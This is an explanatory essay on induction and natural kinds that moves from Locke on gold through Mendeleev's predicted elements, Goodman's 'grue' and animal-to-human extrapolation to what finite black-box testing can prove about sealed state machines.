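Scholars still disagree about whether Locke assumed shared essences. Nauta (2025), in *Locke and Natural Kinds*, argues that none of the passages cited as evidence shows that he did. Nauta grants that Locke's principles leave shared essences possible, but says that for Locke we could never know whether they exist. Shapiro (1999), in *Toward 'Perfect Collections of Properties'*, takes a middle position. Locke urges us to improve our lists of gold's qualities, and Shapiro thinks the aim is to match some structure that the samples share. Natural kinds would then depend partly on nature and partly on our interest in finding such structures. Shapiro also describes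 a reading by Martha Brandt Bolton that brings Locke close to Kripke and Putnam. On Bolton's reading, a thing counts as gold only if it has all the properties that flow from the inner constitution of actual gold.

Later chemistry supports Locke for some substances and his critics for others. "Vitriol", one of his examples of a name that covers unlike samples, turned out to cover several different salts, including those of iron, copper and zinc, while gold proved to be a single element. Michael Ayers, another Locke scholar, has argued that atomic numbers show real gaps between kinds of matter, since nothing lies between 78 and 79. Crane (2003) replies in *Locke's Theory of Classification* that Locke never denied that we could find such gaps.

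Locke argues in III.vi.39 that someone has to decide which differences separate one kind from another. Some watches have four wheels and others five, and a watchmaker who knows this must still decide whether they are different kinds of watch. The same question arises for atoms. All natural gold has 118 neutrons in each atom, but nuclear reactors can make gold-198, which has 119. Gold-198 also has 79 protons in each atom, so chemists call it gold, but half of any sample turns into mercury in 2.7 days. Since mercury boils at 357 °C, gold-198 would steadily lose weight in a goldsmith's furnace. If constitution *C* is just "79 protons in each atom", the law that everything with *C* stays fixed is false.

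### Gold in modern chemistry

Chemists can now answer Locke's question about the two acids. Aqua regia contains about three molecules of hydrochloric acid for every molecule of nitric acid. To dissolve, a gold atom has to give up three electrons and become an ion, a charged particle. Chemists express how strongly a substance attracts electrons as a voltage. Under standard conditions, it is about 1.50 volts for gold ions in water but only 0.96 for nitric acid. Nitric acid alone therefore takes hardly any electrons from gold, and the metal stays solid.

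Hydrochloric acid supplies chloride ions, and four of these bind to each gold ion. This lowers gold's figure to about 1.00 volts. That is still slightly above 0.96, but the acids in aqua regia are far more concentrated than the standard conditions assume, which tips the balance towards dissolving. One way to write the overall reaction is:

Au + HNO<sub>3</sub> + 4 HCl → HAuCl<sub>4</sub> + NO + 2 H<sub>2</sub>O

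Silver's figure is 0.80 volts, so nitric acid alone can dissolve it. In aqua regia, however, the chloride that helps the acid dissolve gold combines with silver to form a solid crust of silver chloride, which protects the metal underneath. This is close to the lock-and-key explanation that Locke hoped for, except that chemists measured the voltages rather than deducing them from the number 79.

They have come nearer to deducing gold's colour. A metal absorbs light well when the light has enough energy to lift the metal's electrons from a filled level to an empty one. In silver this takes nearly 4 electronvolts, more than any visible light has, so silver reflects all the colours about equally. In gold it takes about 2.4 electronvolts, the energy of green light with a wavelength of about 517 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Gold absorbs much of the blue and violet light, which has shorter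 wavelengths and more energy, so the light it reflects looks yellow.

Gold differs in colour from silver largely because of relativity. Gold's 79 protons attract the innermost electrons so strongly that they move at roughly 79/137, or 58%, of the speed of light. The resulting relativistic effects change the energies of electrons throughout the atom, which narrows the energy gap an electron must cross to absorb light. Calculations that ignore relativity predict that gold would look silvery.

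Chemists can even study a metal without having any of it, which is something like what Locke described in IV.vi.11. They have calculated many properties of roentgenium, the element below gold in the periodic table, although laboratories have only ever made a few atoms at a time. But those calculations rely on approximations and on laws that physicists tested on other elements. They also leave the gap that Locke saw between particles and sensations. Physics predicts which light gold reflects, but we know from people's experience that this light looks yellow.

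Not everything with atomic number 79 looks yellow, either. Gold particles 10 to 20 nanometres across, suspended in water, look red. Light makes the free electrons in each particle swing together, most strongly at a wavelength of about 520 nanometres, so the particles absorb green light and let red through. Larger particles and clumps can look purple or blue, and the colour also shifts if the particles are in glass instead of water. Glassmakers in Locke's time used gold to make ruby-red glass. The particles in that glass are gold for Kripke and Putnam, but not by Locke's definition of gold as a yellow body.

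Gold's fixedness also has limits. Gold melts at 1,064 °C, and published figures for its boiling point at normal air pressure range from about 2,800 to 2,970 °C, but it evaporates slowly at much lower temperatures. At about 1,370 °C, its vapour pressure is one pascal, or a hundred-thousandth of an atmosphere. The kinetic theory of gases implies that a gold surface at this temperature in a vacuum can lose about half a gram per square centimetre every hour. Manufacturers use this evaporation to coat glass with thin films of gold. In a goldsmith's furnace the metal is usually cooler, and air molecules knock most of the escaping atoms back, so the loss is too small for the smith to notice. A true version of "all gold is fixed" would have to specify the temperature, the pressure, the length of time and how much loss is negligible.

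## How far do observed patterns reach, and what does a mechanism add?

Chemists can state the limits of gold's fixedness because they know a lot about its atoms. Observation without such knowledge can also support predictions far beyond the cases already seen. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described in detail three elements that nobody had observed, and within fifteen years chemists found all three, with nearly the properties he had described. Nobody yet knew that atoms contain electrons or have a nucleus, and Mendeleev had only the observable properties of the known elements to work from.

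### Predicting an element nobody had seen

Mendeleev listed the sixty or so known elements in order of atomic weight, the mass of an element's atoms compared with those of hydrogen. Similar properties kept recurring along the list. Lithium, sodium and potassium are all soft metals that react with water, though several quite different elements lie between each and the next. He put similar elements in the same group and called the recurrence the periodic law. In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871), Mendeleev wrote that chemists could derive an element's properties from those of its two neighbours in the same row and two in the same group.

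He applied this to indium, whose atomic weight was uncertain. Chemists knew that 38 grams of indium combine with 8 grams of oxygen, but not how many atoms of each the oxide contained. If it had two indium atoms for each oxygen atom, the atomic weight would be 38, but potassium already had that place. A one-to-one ratio would make it 76, but the relevant group had no gap between zinc at 65 and strontium at 87. Two indium atoms for every three oxygen atoms would make it 114, and there was an empty place between cadmium at 112 and tin at 118, so he chose 114. The modern figure is 114.8.

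Two more places were empty between zinc (atomic weight 65) and arsenic (75). Mendeleev called the missing elements eka-aluminium and eka-silicon, after the elements above them ("eka" is Sanskrit for "one"). Three equal steps from 65 to 75 would pass through 68.3 and 71.7, and he gave the atomic weights as about 68 and 72. To estimate density, he used atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. Zinc's was 9 and arsenic's 14, and he put eka-aluminium's at 11.5. Dividing 68 by 11.5 gives a density of 5.9. He gave the density as roughly 6.0 in 1871 and as 5.9 in 1875.

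In August 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran saw an unfamiliar violet line in the spectrum of material from a zinc ore. He named the new metal gallium. The predictions and early observations in the table come from Atomistry's *Eka-aluminium*, and the modern figures come from the University of Cambridge's *Gallium*.

| Property | Eka-aluminium, as predicted | Gallium, as measured |
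|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.9 to 6.0 | 5.91 |
| Melting point | low | 29.8 °C |
| Effect of air | none | none |
| Oxide | two metal atoms to three of oxygen | the same |
| Chloride | evaporates more easily than zinc chloride | the same |
| Sulphate | forms alums (a family of double salts) | the same |
| Sulphide | hydrogen sulphide precipitates it | only in special circumstances |
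| Means of discovery | probably the spectroscope | the spectroscope |

Lecoq de Boisbaudran's first measurement of gallium's density was too low. Sztejnberg (2022), in *Paul-Émile (François) Lecoq de Boisbaudran (1838-1912)*, quotes his account. In May 1876 he measured the density of 64 milligrams of gallium as 4.7, which seemed reasonable to him because the average for aluminium and indium, the elements above and below it, is about 4.8. He then noticed that gallium solidified under water sometimes crackled when he heated it, and he suspected that it had trapped air or water. When he heated the metal strongly and let it solidify in dry air, small samples gave densities between 5.5 and 6.2. A single ingot of 58 centigrams gave 5.90 and then 5.97.

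The prediction of gallium's melting point was less successful than the table suggests. In *About a New Metal, Gallium* (1877), Lecoq de Boisbaudran wrote that such a low melting point was hard to reconcile with the theory. Aluminium melts at 660 °C, zinc at 420 °C and indium at 157 °C, so averaging them would not have predicted a metal that melts in the hand. He added that Mendeleev's description might have delayed him by leading him to look for gallium in the solids that ammonia precipitates. Small amounts of gallium stay almost entirely in the solution.

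*The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions of the properties of gallium* (Akeroyd, 2010) presents evidence that Lecoq de Boisbaudran had also predicted gallium, using the older idea of triads, sets of three similar elements in which the middle one is roughly the average of the others. Some scholars doubt that Mendeleev relied on his table to make his predictions, though *How Mendeleev issued his predictions* defends the view that he did.

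Philosophers disagree about how much these successes should have added to chemists' confidence. Patrick Maher pointed out in 1988 that gallium and scandium added only two elements to a table of 62. He thought two more elements were too few to explain why chemists then confidently expected the third predicted element, germanium, unless a correct prediction counts for more than a fact the theory was built to fit. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, find little evidence that chemists changed their minds so suddenly. They think it mattered just as much that the table could later accommodate argon, which Mendeleev had not predicted. On either view, Mendeleev had correctly inferred several properties of unobserved elements from observed ones.

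### Where the pattern failed

Many of Mendeleev's other predictions failed. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, discusses the historian of chemistry Eric Scerri's count of eight successes and seven failures. Stewart thinks the count is too harsh, because five of the failures come from one mistake. Mendeleev's table alternated rows of seven and eleven elements, which worked as far as barium. Next come the lanthanides, metals so alike that they do not fit into the usual groups. He continued the pattern anyway, and predicted elements resembling niobium, cadmium and iodine where no such elements exist.

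The remaining two were the ether, which physicists thought carried light, and coronium, a supposed gas in the sun's outer atmosphere. Mendeleev classed both as elements lighter than hydrogen, where he had no neighbouring elements to reason from. The green light that people attributed to coronium comes from iron that has lost many of its electrons.

Better use of the elements' observable properties would have corrected the lanthanide mistake. In 1905, before physicists had discovered the atomic nucleus, the chemist Alfred Werner published a table that set the lanthanides apart from the main rows. Stewart notes that Mendeleev could have used the same information.

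Tellurium is a harder case. Its chemical behaviour put it before iodine, but chemists had measured its atomic weight as 128 and iodine's as 127. In 1869 Mendeleev concluded that the tellurium measurement was wrong and the true figure lay between 123 and 126. The Czech chemist Bohuslav Brauner measured it again and got about 125. In an 1889 lecture that he also called *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev presented this as a confirmation of his law, while admitting that chemists did not understand why the law held. But the old measurement was right, since the modern figures are 127.6 for tellurium and 126.9 for iodine.

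Lecoq de Boisbaudran and Brauner both repeated a measurement and got the figure Mendeleev expected, but only Lecoq de Boisbaudran's was correct. In 1913 the English physicist Henry Moseley measured the X-rays that different elements emit. The square root of the frequency rose by almost equal steps from each element to the next, and he inferred that the positive charge of the nucleus, the atomic number, increased by one with each step. Tellurium's atomic number is 52 and iodine's is 53, so tellurium comes first even though its atoms are heavier on average.

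Atomic numbers also show how many elements are missing. Barium is number 56 and tantalum is 73, so sixteen elements belong between them. Physicists later explained this long stretch by the way electrons fill the atom. The inner constitution can also give a reason to doubt that a pattern will continue. Stewart warns that most of what chemists say about elements beyond number 100 rests on the groups those elements supposedly belong to. Flerovium, number 114, sits below lead, but in some experiments it seemed to behave like a noble gas. The relativistic effects that make gold yellow are stronger in heavier atoms, which is one reason to trust the groups less for those elements.

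### Which pattern should we project?

Ordering the elements by weight gives almost the same list as ordering them by atomic number, so nearly all of Mendeleev's evidence fitted both orderings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that every set of observations fits rival patterns, and he invented the word "grue" to make the point. Something is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. This definition adapts the one in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* to a fixed date.

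Every emerald that anyone has observed so far is green, and so every one of them is also grue. A thousand green emeralds are a thousand instances of "all emeralds are green" and a thousand instances of "all emeralds are grue". But the two claims disagree about emeralds that nobody finds until 2100, since the second implies that they are blue. (Jewellers actually define an emerald as a green beryl, so Locke would call "all emeralds are green" trifling. The puzzle works just as well if we say that gold is fixed when tested before 2100 and volatile otherwise.)

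Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which applies to things observed before that date if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if observed before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date.

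Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the problem. Our past habits of speech are certainly an odd basis for predicting the colour of stones still underground. Chemists in 1913 had made far more predictions from atomic weight than from atomic number, but atomic number was the better guide.

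The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave another answer in 1975. A diner who has only ever seen red lobsters shouldn't expect the lobsters in the sea to be red if he knows that the ones he saw were red only because somebody had cooked them. Likewise, the emeralds we have seen are grue only because we saw them before 2100. If nobody had found them, they would still have been green, and so they would not have been grue.

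This seems right, but it assumes that looking at an emerald does not affect its colour. We have good reason to believe that, because traces of chromium or vanadium make the crystal green, and they are there whether or not anyone looks. But this reason is a belief about causes, which is not included in the list of observed green stones.

We also can't reject a pattern just because it changes at some point. The king of Siam's experience fitted "water is always liquid" and "water is liquid when warm and hard when cold" equally well, and the second, odder claim was true. Cold is the sort of thing that could affect water, but we know of no way for the date to affect an emerald.

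### Kinds whose qualities stay together

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a general prediction, while in other cases a huge number of instances without one known exception proves very little. When a careful chemist reports the properties of a new substance, we expect every other sample to have them. But although people had seen only black crows since the beginning of history, Mill thought they should still believe a reliable witness who reported a grey one.

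Part of Mill's answer was that members of some classes have much more in common than members of others. White things share little apart from being white, but samples of sulphur share more properties than anyone has managed to list, and so do horses. He called classes like sulphur and horses "Kinds". Gallium seems to be one, since nobody thought it necessary to measure the density of every piece after Lecoq de Boisbaudran had measured his ingot.

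Mill thought that some of a Kind's properties might be ultimate, in which case no common cause would explain why they occur together and we could only observe that they do. The American philosopher Richard Boyd gave causes a much larger role in work he published from the 1980s onwards. On his account, many natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters". Their properties tend to occur together because some mechanism produces or maintains the cluster, although a member may lack any one of them.

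Swans resemble one another because they share ancestors and breed with one another. A biologist who has studied a few therefore has some reason to expect similar skeletons, feeding habits and nests in the rest. This does not guarantee that all swans are white, and in 1697 a Dutch expedition found black ones in Australia. A small genetic change can alter a bird's colour, but it takes many changes to alter its skeleton, so someone who knew this would have been more confident that all swans had similar skeletons than that they were all white.

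If Boyd is right, anyone who uses a few samples to predict the rest relies on something to keep the kind's qualities together. In gallium this is the structure of the atom, so the inner constitution matters to the prediction even when nobody has observed it. But Mendeleev could rely on it without knowing what it was, as goldsmiths had always done with gold. For animals, part of the cause is outside the individual, because animals interbreed with one another.

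Relying on an unknown cause is risky because we may not know which things belong to the same kind. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two different minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. They look alike, and carvers use both for the same ornaments. Nephrite has a density of about 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre and jadeite about 3.3. Someone who had measured the density of a thousand pieces of nephrite and predicted the same density for all jade would have been wrong about jadeite.

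### What counts as a mechanism?

Boyd's account depends on the idea of a mechanism, which philosophers have since tried to define more carefully. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from start to finish. In the Strasbourg clock, the entities are wheels, weights and a hammer, and the activities include turning, falling and striking. The organisation matters too, because the same parts loose in a box would not be a clock.

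Which parts of a mechanism to mention depends on the purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this literature to research on neural networks, and uses the firing of a nerve cell as an example. A scientist studying the whole brain can treat the firing as a single step, while another can explain it by describing the channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and neither is the only correct way to divide up the brain.

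The philosopher James Woodward explains the practical value of this knowledge in *Making Things Happen* (2003). A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, because a drop in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Woodward counts a relation between two things as causal if it still holds under at least some interventions. An intervention changes one thing in a way that can affect the other only through that change.

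A relation can pass this test over a limited range. Doubling the weight on a spring doubles how far it stretches, until the load is heavy enough to deform the metal. The rule is still useful below that load, and knowing how the metal holds together helps an engineer estimate where the rule will fail. "Gold is fixed" also holds only over a limited range.

### From rats and mice to people

Medical researchers often have to predict how people will respond to something they have tested only on animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines such inferences in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), and one of his main cases is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on maize and peanuts. In an experiment that Gerald Wogan and colleagues published in 1974, all 28 rats whose food contained 100 parts per billion of it developed liver tumours. Adult mice can eat far more of the poison without developing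 tumours. Rats and mice are equally distant relatives of ours, so we cannot tell from these results alone which of them people will resemble.

The way the liver processes aflatoxin gives a reason to choose between rats and mice as guides to humans. Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound that can attach to a cell's DNA. When the cell copies the damaged DNA, it may make errors, and some of these lead to cancer. Another enzyme can neutralise the compound before it reaches the DNA by joining it to a small molecule called glutathione. Mice, rats and humans all produce the reactive compound, but mice have a form of the neutralising enzyme that works on it much faster than the forms in rats and humans. Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to humans in this case.

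The same mechanism helps us work out when "mice resist aflatoxin" should fail. Newborn mice make little of the fast enzyme, and aflatoxin does give them liver tumours. In 2010 Zoran Ilic and colleagues reported that mice bred without the gene for this enzyme had, after a dose of aflatoxin, roughly a hundred times as much of the poison attached to their DNA as ordinary mice. That experiment is close to an ideal intervention in Woodward's sense. Someone who had only watched healthy adult mice eat aflatoxin would have had no reason to expect either result.

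We can correctly infer from the comparison with rats that aflatoxin endangers people, but not how much. In 1994 Geng-Sun Qian and colleagues reported on a study of more than 18,000 men in Shanghai. The risk of liver cancer was about three times the usual level in men with signs of aflatoxin exposure, about seven times in men with hepatitis B, and about 59 times in men with both. The rats did not have hepatitis B, so studying their livers more closely would not have revealed this combined effect. Locke's warning that a body's powers depend on what surrounds it applies here too.

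### How much do we have to know already?

A sceptic can object that researchers discovered all of this by observation. They learned what the enzymes do through experiments and, as Hume argued about causal laws in general, could not have deduced it by thought alone. On this view, a mechanism is a set of smaller observed patterns, each of which could fail in the next case.

That is true, so knowing a mechanism does not by itself make a general prediction certain. But the smaller patterns can still provide evidence that the larger one cannot. Researchers may not feed people aflatoxin to see who gets cancer, but they can mix it with human liver enzymes in a test tube. Evidence about how glutathione neutralises poisons also comes from many other chemicals and species. A prediction about people can therefore rest on far more than a few experiments with rats.

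Researchers still need to observe the whole system. Williams and colleagues argue that contrasting mechanisms with behaviour is misleading, because an internal part helps to explain something only once researchers have shown its effect on what the whole system does. In the 1980s, doctors had a plausible mechanism for preventing deaths after heart attacks. Patients with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppressed those beats. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but could also cause fatal ones.

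Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised a different problem in *Brute Science* (1996), a critique of animal experiments. To know that rats are a good model for humans, we have to know that the relevant mechanisms are alike in both. But if we already know how the mechanism works in humans, we don't seem to need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

He replies that we can compare two mechanisms without knowing both completely. Researchers first trace the mechanism in the animal, then check the human version only at the stages where the two species are likely to differ. Checking a late stage can often save work. If aflatoxin can cause cancer only by damaging DNA, any difference in how the liver absorbs, activates or detoxifies it will show up in the amount of DNA damage. Measuring that damage in both species would take the earlier differences into account, even if nobody had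 studied them individually.

This avoids the circularity in principle, but researchers still have to pick the right stages, and they can only do that from experience of how species have differed before. In March 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells by binding to a receptor on their surface. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large, and the developers had checked that the part of the receptor that the antibody binds was the same in monkeys and humans. Within a day all six men were critically ill. In 2010 Eastwood and colleagues traced the different reactions to one class of immune cell, which carries the receptor in humans but not in the monkeys. The developers had not compared which cells carried the receptor in the two species.

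## Can a finite set of tests prove anything about a sealed machine?

The developers of TGN1412 had no complete list of the ways monkeys and humans can differ, so they could not have checked them all. Some machines are simple enough to check completely. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have worked out what we can prove about such a machine by pressing its buttons and watching what it does, without opening the case.

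### A lamp with two buttons

One simple machine is a lamp with two buttons. Button 1 turns the light on and button 0 turns it off. Pressing 1 when the light is already on, or 0 when it is already off, does nothing. The lamp has two states, on and off. Anyone who knows its current state and the next button pressed can predict what the light will do and which state the lamp will be in afterwards.

A finite-state machine is anything that works like this with a limited number of states. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) gives a standard definition, in which the machine has finite sets of inputs, outputs and states, and one of the states is the starting state. For each combination of state and input, one rule gives the next state and another gives the output. The state is the machine's only memory. Our lamp's state depends only on the last button somebody pressed, so the lamp keeps no other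 trace of its past.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare poses a puzzle about a lamp like this. Somebody hands you the lamp without its diagram, and you press the buttons in various orders for an hour. Everything you see fits the two-state description, but it may also fit a trick lamp that behaves the same way until somebody presses 1 four times in a row. If the fourth press turns the trick lamp off, that lamp needs four states: off, on after one press, on after two, and on after three.

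In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore asked whether an experimenter can work out a sealed machine's state diagram from its inputs and outputs alone. He showed that no finite experiment is enough if the experimenter knows nothing else about the machine. For example, if the longest sequence tried is a thousand button presses, a machine that counts its presses and malfunctions on the 1,001st will give the same results as one that never malfunctions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, although experimenters can identify a large share of them.

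Even unlimited testing would not reveal everything inside. Suppose a lamp also keeps track of whether the number of presses is odd or even, but this never affects the light. It has four states instead of two, yet no sequence of presses could distinguish it from the simple lamp. Two machines are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Testing can therefore identify a machine at most up to equivalence, which means finding some machine that would always respond in the same way. Testers usually look for the smallest one. They would then know how the sealed machine responds to any sequence of inputs, but not its inner constitution, just as the visitor to Strasbourg could watch the clock forever without learning how many wheels it has.

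### What a limit on the states adds

Now suppose we know that the lamp has at most two states, and that we can reset it to its starting state whenever we like. In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) cite the fact that if two machines with at most *n* states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will make them respond differently. For two states that is three presses, and there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of three presses. If we try all eight, we have proved how the lamp will respond to every sequence, however long.

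The trick lamp passes the same eight tests, because none is long enough to include four presses. Anyone who wrongly believed it had only two states would draw a false conclusion from accurate results. If we know only that the lamp has at most four states, we need sequences of seven presses. Of the 128 such sequences, eight begin with four 1s and so expose the trick.

Testers call a set of tests "complete" if no faulty machine within the assumed limits can pass it. Vaandrager notes that a finite complete set exists if we assume a bound on the number of states. Peled and colleagues also assume that the tester knows all possible inputs and can always reset the machine, and that the machine is deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always has the same result. Without a reset or a supply of identical copies, a single input that blew the fuse would end the experiment.

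A bound on the number of states can even rule out a mechanical version of Goodman's "grue", whereas looking at more green emeralds could never rule out the original. A lamp that works normally until 2100 and then swaps its buttons would have to keep track of the time, and counting the days from 2026 would take about 27,000 states. If we know that the lamp has only two states, we can rule this out today, unless the lamp receives the date from outside. In that case the date is one of its inputs, and we have to test that too.

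### The combination lock

Running eight tests or 128 is easy, but the number of tests grows quickly. Peled and colleagues show this with a machine whose *n* states form a line. In each state except the last, one button moves the machine forward and every other button sends it back to the start. In the last state, no button works until somebody resets the machine. They call this a combination lock, although it freezes where an ordinary lock would open. To reach the last state, someone has to press the right *n* − 1 buttons in a row. A tester who never does so can't tell the machine from one that accepts every press forever.

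Suppose a machine has *p* buttons and at most *n* states, and a tester wants to prove that it can never freeze. Peled and colleagues prove a lower limit on the work this can take:

1. Suppose the machine is in fact harmless and accepts every press.
2. There are *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup> possible codes of *n* − 1 presses, because each press can be any of the *p* buttons.
3. If the tester makes fewer than *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup> presses in total, there are fewer than *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup> places where a code could start. So at least one code never appears in the record as an unbroken run.
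4. A combination lock with that missing code would have accepted every one of the same presses. The tester would have seen nothing different and had no reason to press anything different.
5. So the record fits a harmless machine and also fits one that can freeze, and it does not prove that this machine is harmless.

No strategy can avoid this, even one that chooses each press based on earlier results. But trying every code is enough. An *n*-state machine can get to any reachable state in at most *n* − 1 presses, since a longer route would pass through some state twice and we could cut out the loop. The tester can therefore reset the machine, enter a code, press one more button to see whether the machine has frozen, and repeat for every code.

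If the machine has ten buttons and at most seven states, the tester can check it by trying every six-digit code. Trying all million (10<sup>6</sup>) codes takes about twelve days at one test a second. If the machine passes every test, the tester has proved that it never freezes.

Suppose the manufacturer then mentions that the machine might have an eighth state. The same test results no longer prove the point. An eight-state lock has a seven-digit code, and each test consisted of six digits and one further press. Even if one test happened to enter the full code, the tester would have pressed reset before finding out that the machine had frozen. The million passed tests therefore rule out none of the ten million seven-digit codes.

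| Most states the machine could have | Length of the longest code | Tests needed with ten buttons | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 8 | 7 | 10 million | 4 months |
| 11 | 10 | 10 billion | 317 years |
| 21 | 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 trillion years |

The tests still prove something when nobody knows how many states the machine has. As Peled and colleagues point out, a tester who finds no error can conclude that either the machine is correct or its size exceeds some limit, which depends on how much testing was done. In our example, the million tests prove that the machine either never freezes or has at least eight states. If we also know that it has at most seven, we can conclude that it never freezes.

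We can apply Locke's argument about gold to sealed machines, since a list of passed tests does not entail anything about an untested sequence. Locke thought that certainty about gold would require knowing its real essence and what follows from it. For a finite-state machine, the tester needs only an upper limit on the number of states, not the state diagram itself.

### How could anyone know the limit?

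Testing a sealed machine from outside can't establish a limit on how many states it has, because a machine with more states could always have passed the same tests. To set a limit, somebody has to build the machine, open it, or have some other reason to believe that it is small.

One way to find an upper limit on the number of states is to count the machine's memory. MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a machine that stores its state in *K* bits has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> states, one for each combination of bits. A lamp with one bit of memory has at most two states. Five bits allow 32, and a 32-state lock with ten buttons has 10<sup>31</sup> possible codes. One kilobyte allows a number of states with 2,467 digits. A language model that starts each conversation afresh also has a limit, if we treat the conversation so far as its state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and room for 100,000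 of them, the limit is roughly 10<sup>470,000</sup> states. These limits are correct, but nobody could run all the tests they require.

Peled and colleagues suggest estimating the size of only the part of the system that matters for the question. For example, a telephone switch may run on millions of lines of code, but the tester may only want to check call waiting. If call waiting behaves like a much smaller machine, the tester can use that machine's size as *n*. This makes the work manageable, but the conclusion is no more certain than the estimate.

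The whole diagram is far more useful than a limit. A machine with seven states and ten buttons has at most 70 arrows in its diagram, and someone can follow them all in a few minutes to see whether any route leads to a dead end, instead of running a million tests. If the diagram contains a code, a tester can enter it with six presses and use ten more to confirm that every button is dead.

The diagram has to describe the actual machine. Checking this is called conformance testing, and it can take surprisingly few button presses. Peled and colleagues describe a method that M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow developed in the 1970s. For a design with *l* states and a machine with at most *n* states and *p* buttons, the number of presses grows in proportion to *l*<sup>2</sup>*np*<sup>*n*−*l*+1</sup>. If the design has seven distinct states and the machine can't have more, this comes to 3,430 presses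 with ten buttons, leaving aside a constant factor.

Proving that a seven-state machine never freezes took a million tests because the harmless machine in that proof needs only one state, which leaves six in which to hide a code. Far fewer tests are needed when the design has seven distinct states and the tester finds all seven in the machine, because none are left over. Each further state the machine might have multiplies the work by about ten. The difficulty therefore depends mostly on how many states the machine might have that the tester has not yet accounted for.

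### Trying every input

Some devices have no memory, so their output depends only on the present input. If such a device has a finite number of possible inputs, we can test them all. A circuit that multiplies two whole numbers between 0 and 255 has 65,536 possible input pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. Programmers sometimes test a function of a single 32-bit number on all 4.3 billion possible values. Testing every value of a 64-bit number would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second.

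In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The errors came from missing entries in a table built into the chip. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would be inaccurate. Nobody could have tested every pair of numbers, but an engineer could have found the gaps by checking the table entry by entry.

Even an exhaustive test, which leaves no input untried, cannot prove what a device will do tomorrow unless we make assumptions about its inside. The multiplying circuit might give a different answer to the same pair if it had a hidden memory, overheated or wore out. To predict its later answers with certainty, we have to know that it has no memory and will not change. Likewise, two tests of an ordinary lamp and its switch are enough only because we know how lamps work and believe that nothing inside is counting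 the presses.

### Finding faults in practice

Testers of real systems seldom have a limit they can trust. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) describe assuming such a limit as typically unrealistic. They see black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues proposed, mainly as a way to find faults quickly.

The method begins with a program that tries input sequences and guesses the state diagram. Vaandrager gives a small example with two buttons, *a* and *b*. At first *a* always produces output A and *b* always produces B, so the program guesses that there is only one state. Then it tries *b*, *b*, *a* and the last output is C instead of A, so it revises its guess to a machine with three states.

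A second program checks each guessed diagram against the rules the system is supposed to obey. If the diagram contains a route that breaks a rule, the tester tries that route on the system. If the system also breaks the rule, it has a fault; otherwise the diagram is wrong, and the result helps to correct it. If the diagram breaks no rules, the tester runs further tests to look for differences between it and the system.

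Pellen and colleagues evaluated this on 77 models of network software and industrial controllers. Where the program could learn the full diagram, checking every guess along the way took only 3.4% as many queries to find violations as waiting to check the full diagram. In the group based on controller software from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, the method found 94% of the safety violations, often without learning the full diagram. One of those systems had 3,966 states, and guesses averaging 29 states were enough to find all five rules it broke.

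They also compared the method with more conventional testing, in which a program generates tests from the rules alone. For each fault, the conventional program could run ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed to find it. It still failed to find about 30% of the faults in any of its fifty attempts, while black-box checking found them all every time.

These results are impressive, but Pellen and colleagues tested simulations rather than the original devices. They built the simulations from diagrams that other researchers had learned by testing the devices. Any fault that those earlier tests never triggered would be absent from the simulations, so nobody could count it as missed. The 94% is therefore a share of the faults in the learned diagrams and does not measure how many combination locks remain in the devices.

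Such testing has found real faults. Vaandrager describes a Lego robot that researchers built to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The resulting diagram had four states and revealed a security flaw. A newer version of the reader had three states and lacked the flaw. Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll examined nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, and found new security flaws in three. In Java's version, the diagram showed an unexpected second route to exchanging data. An attacker could use it to read and alter a client's data while both sides' software treated the connection as secure.

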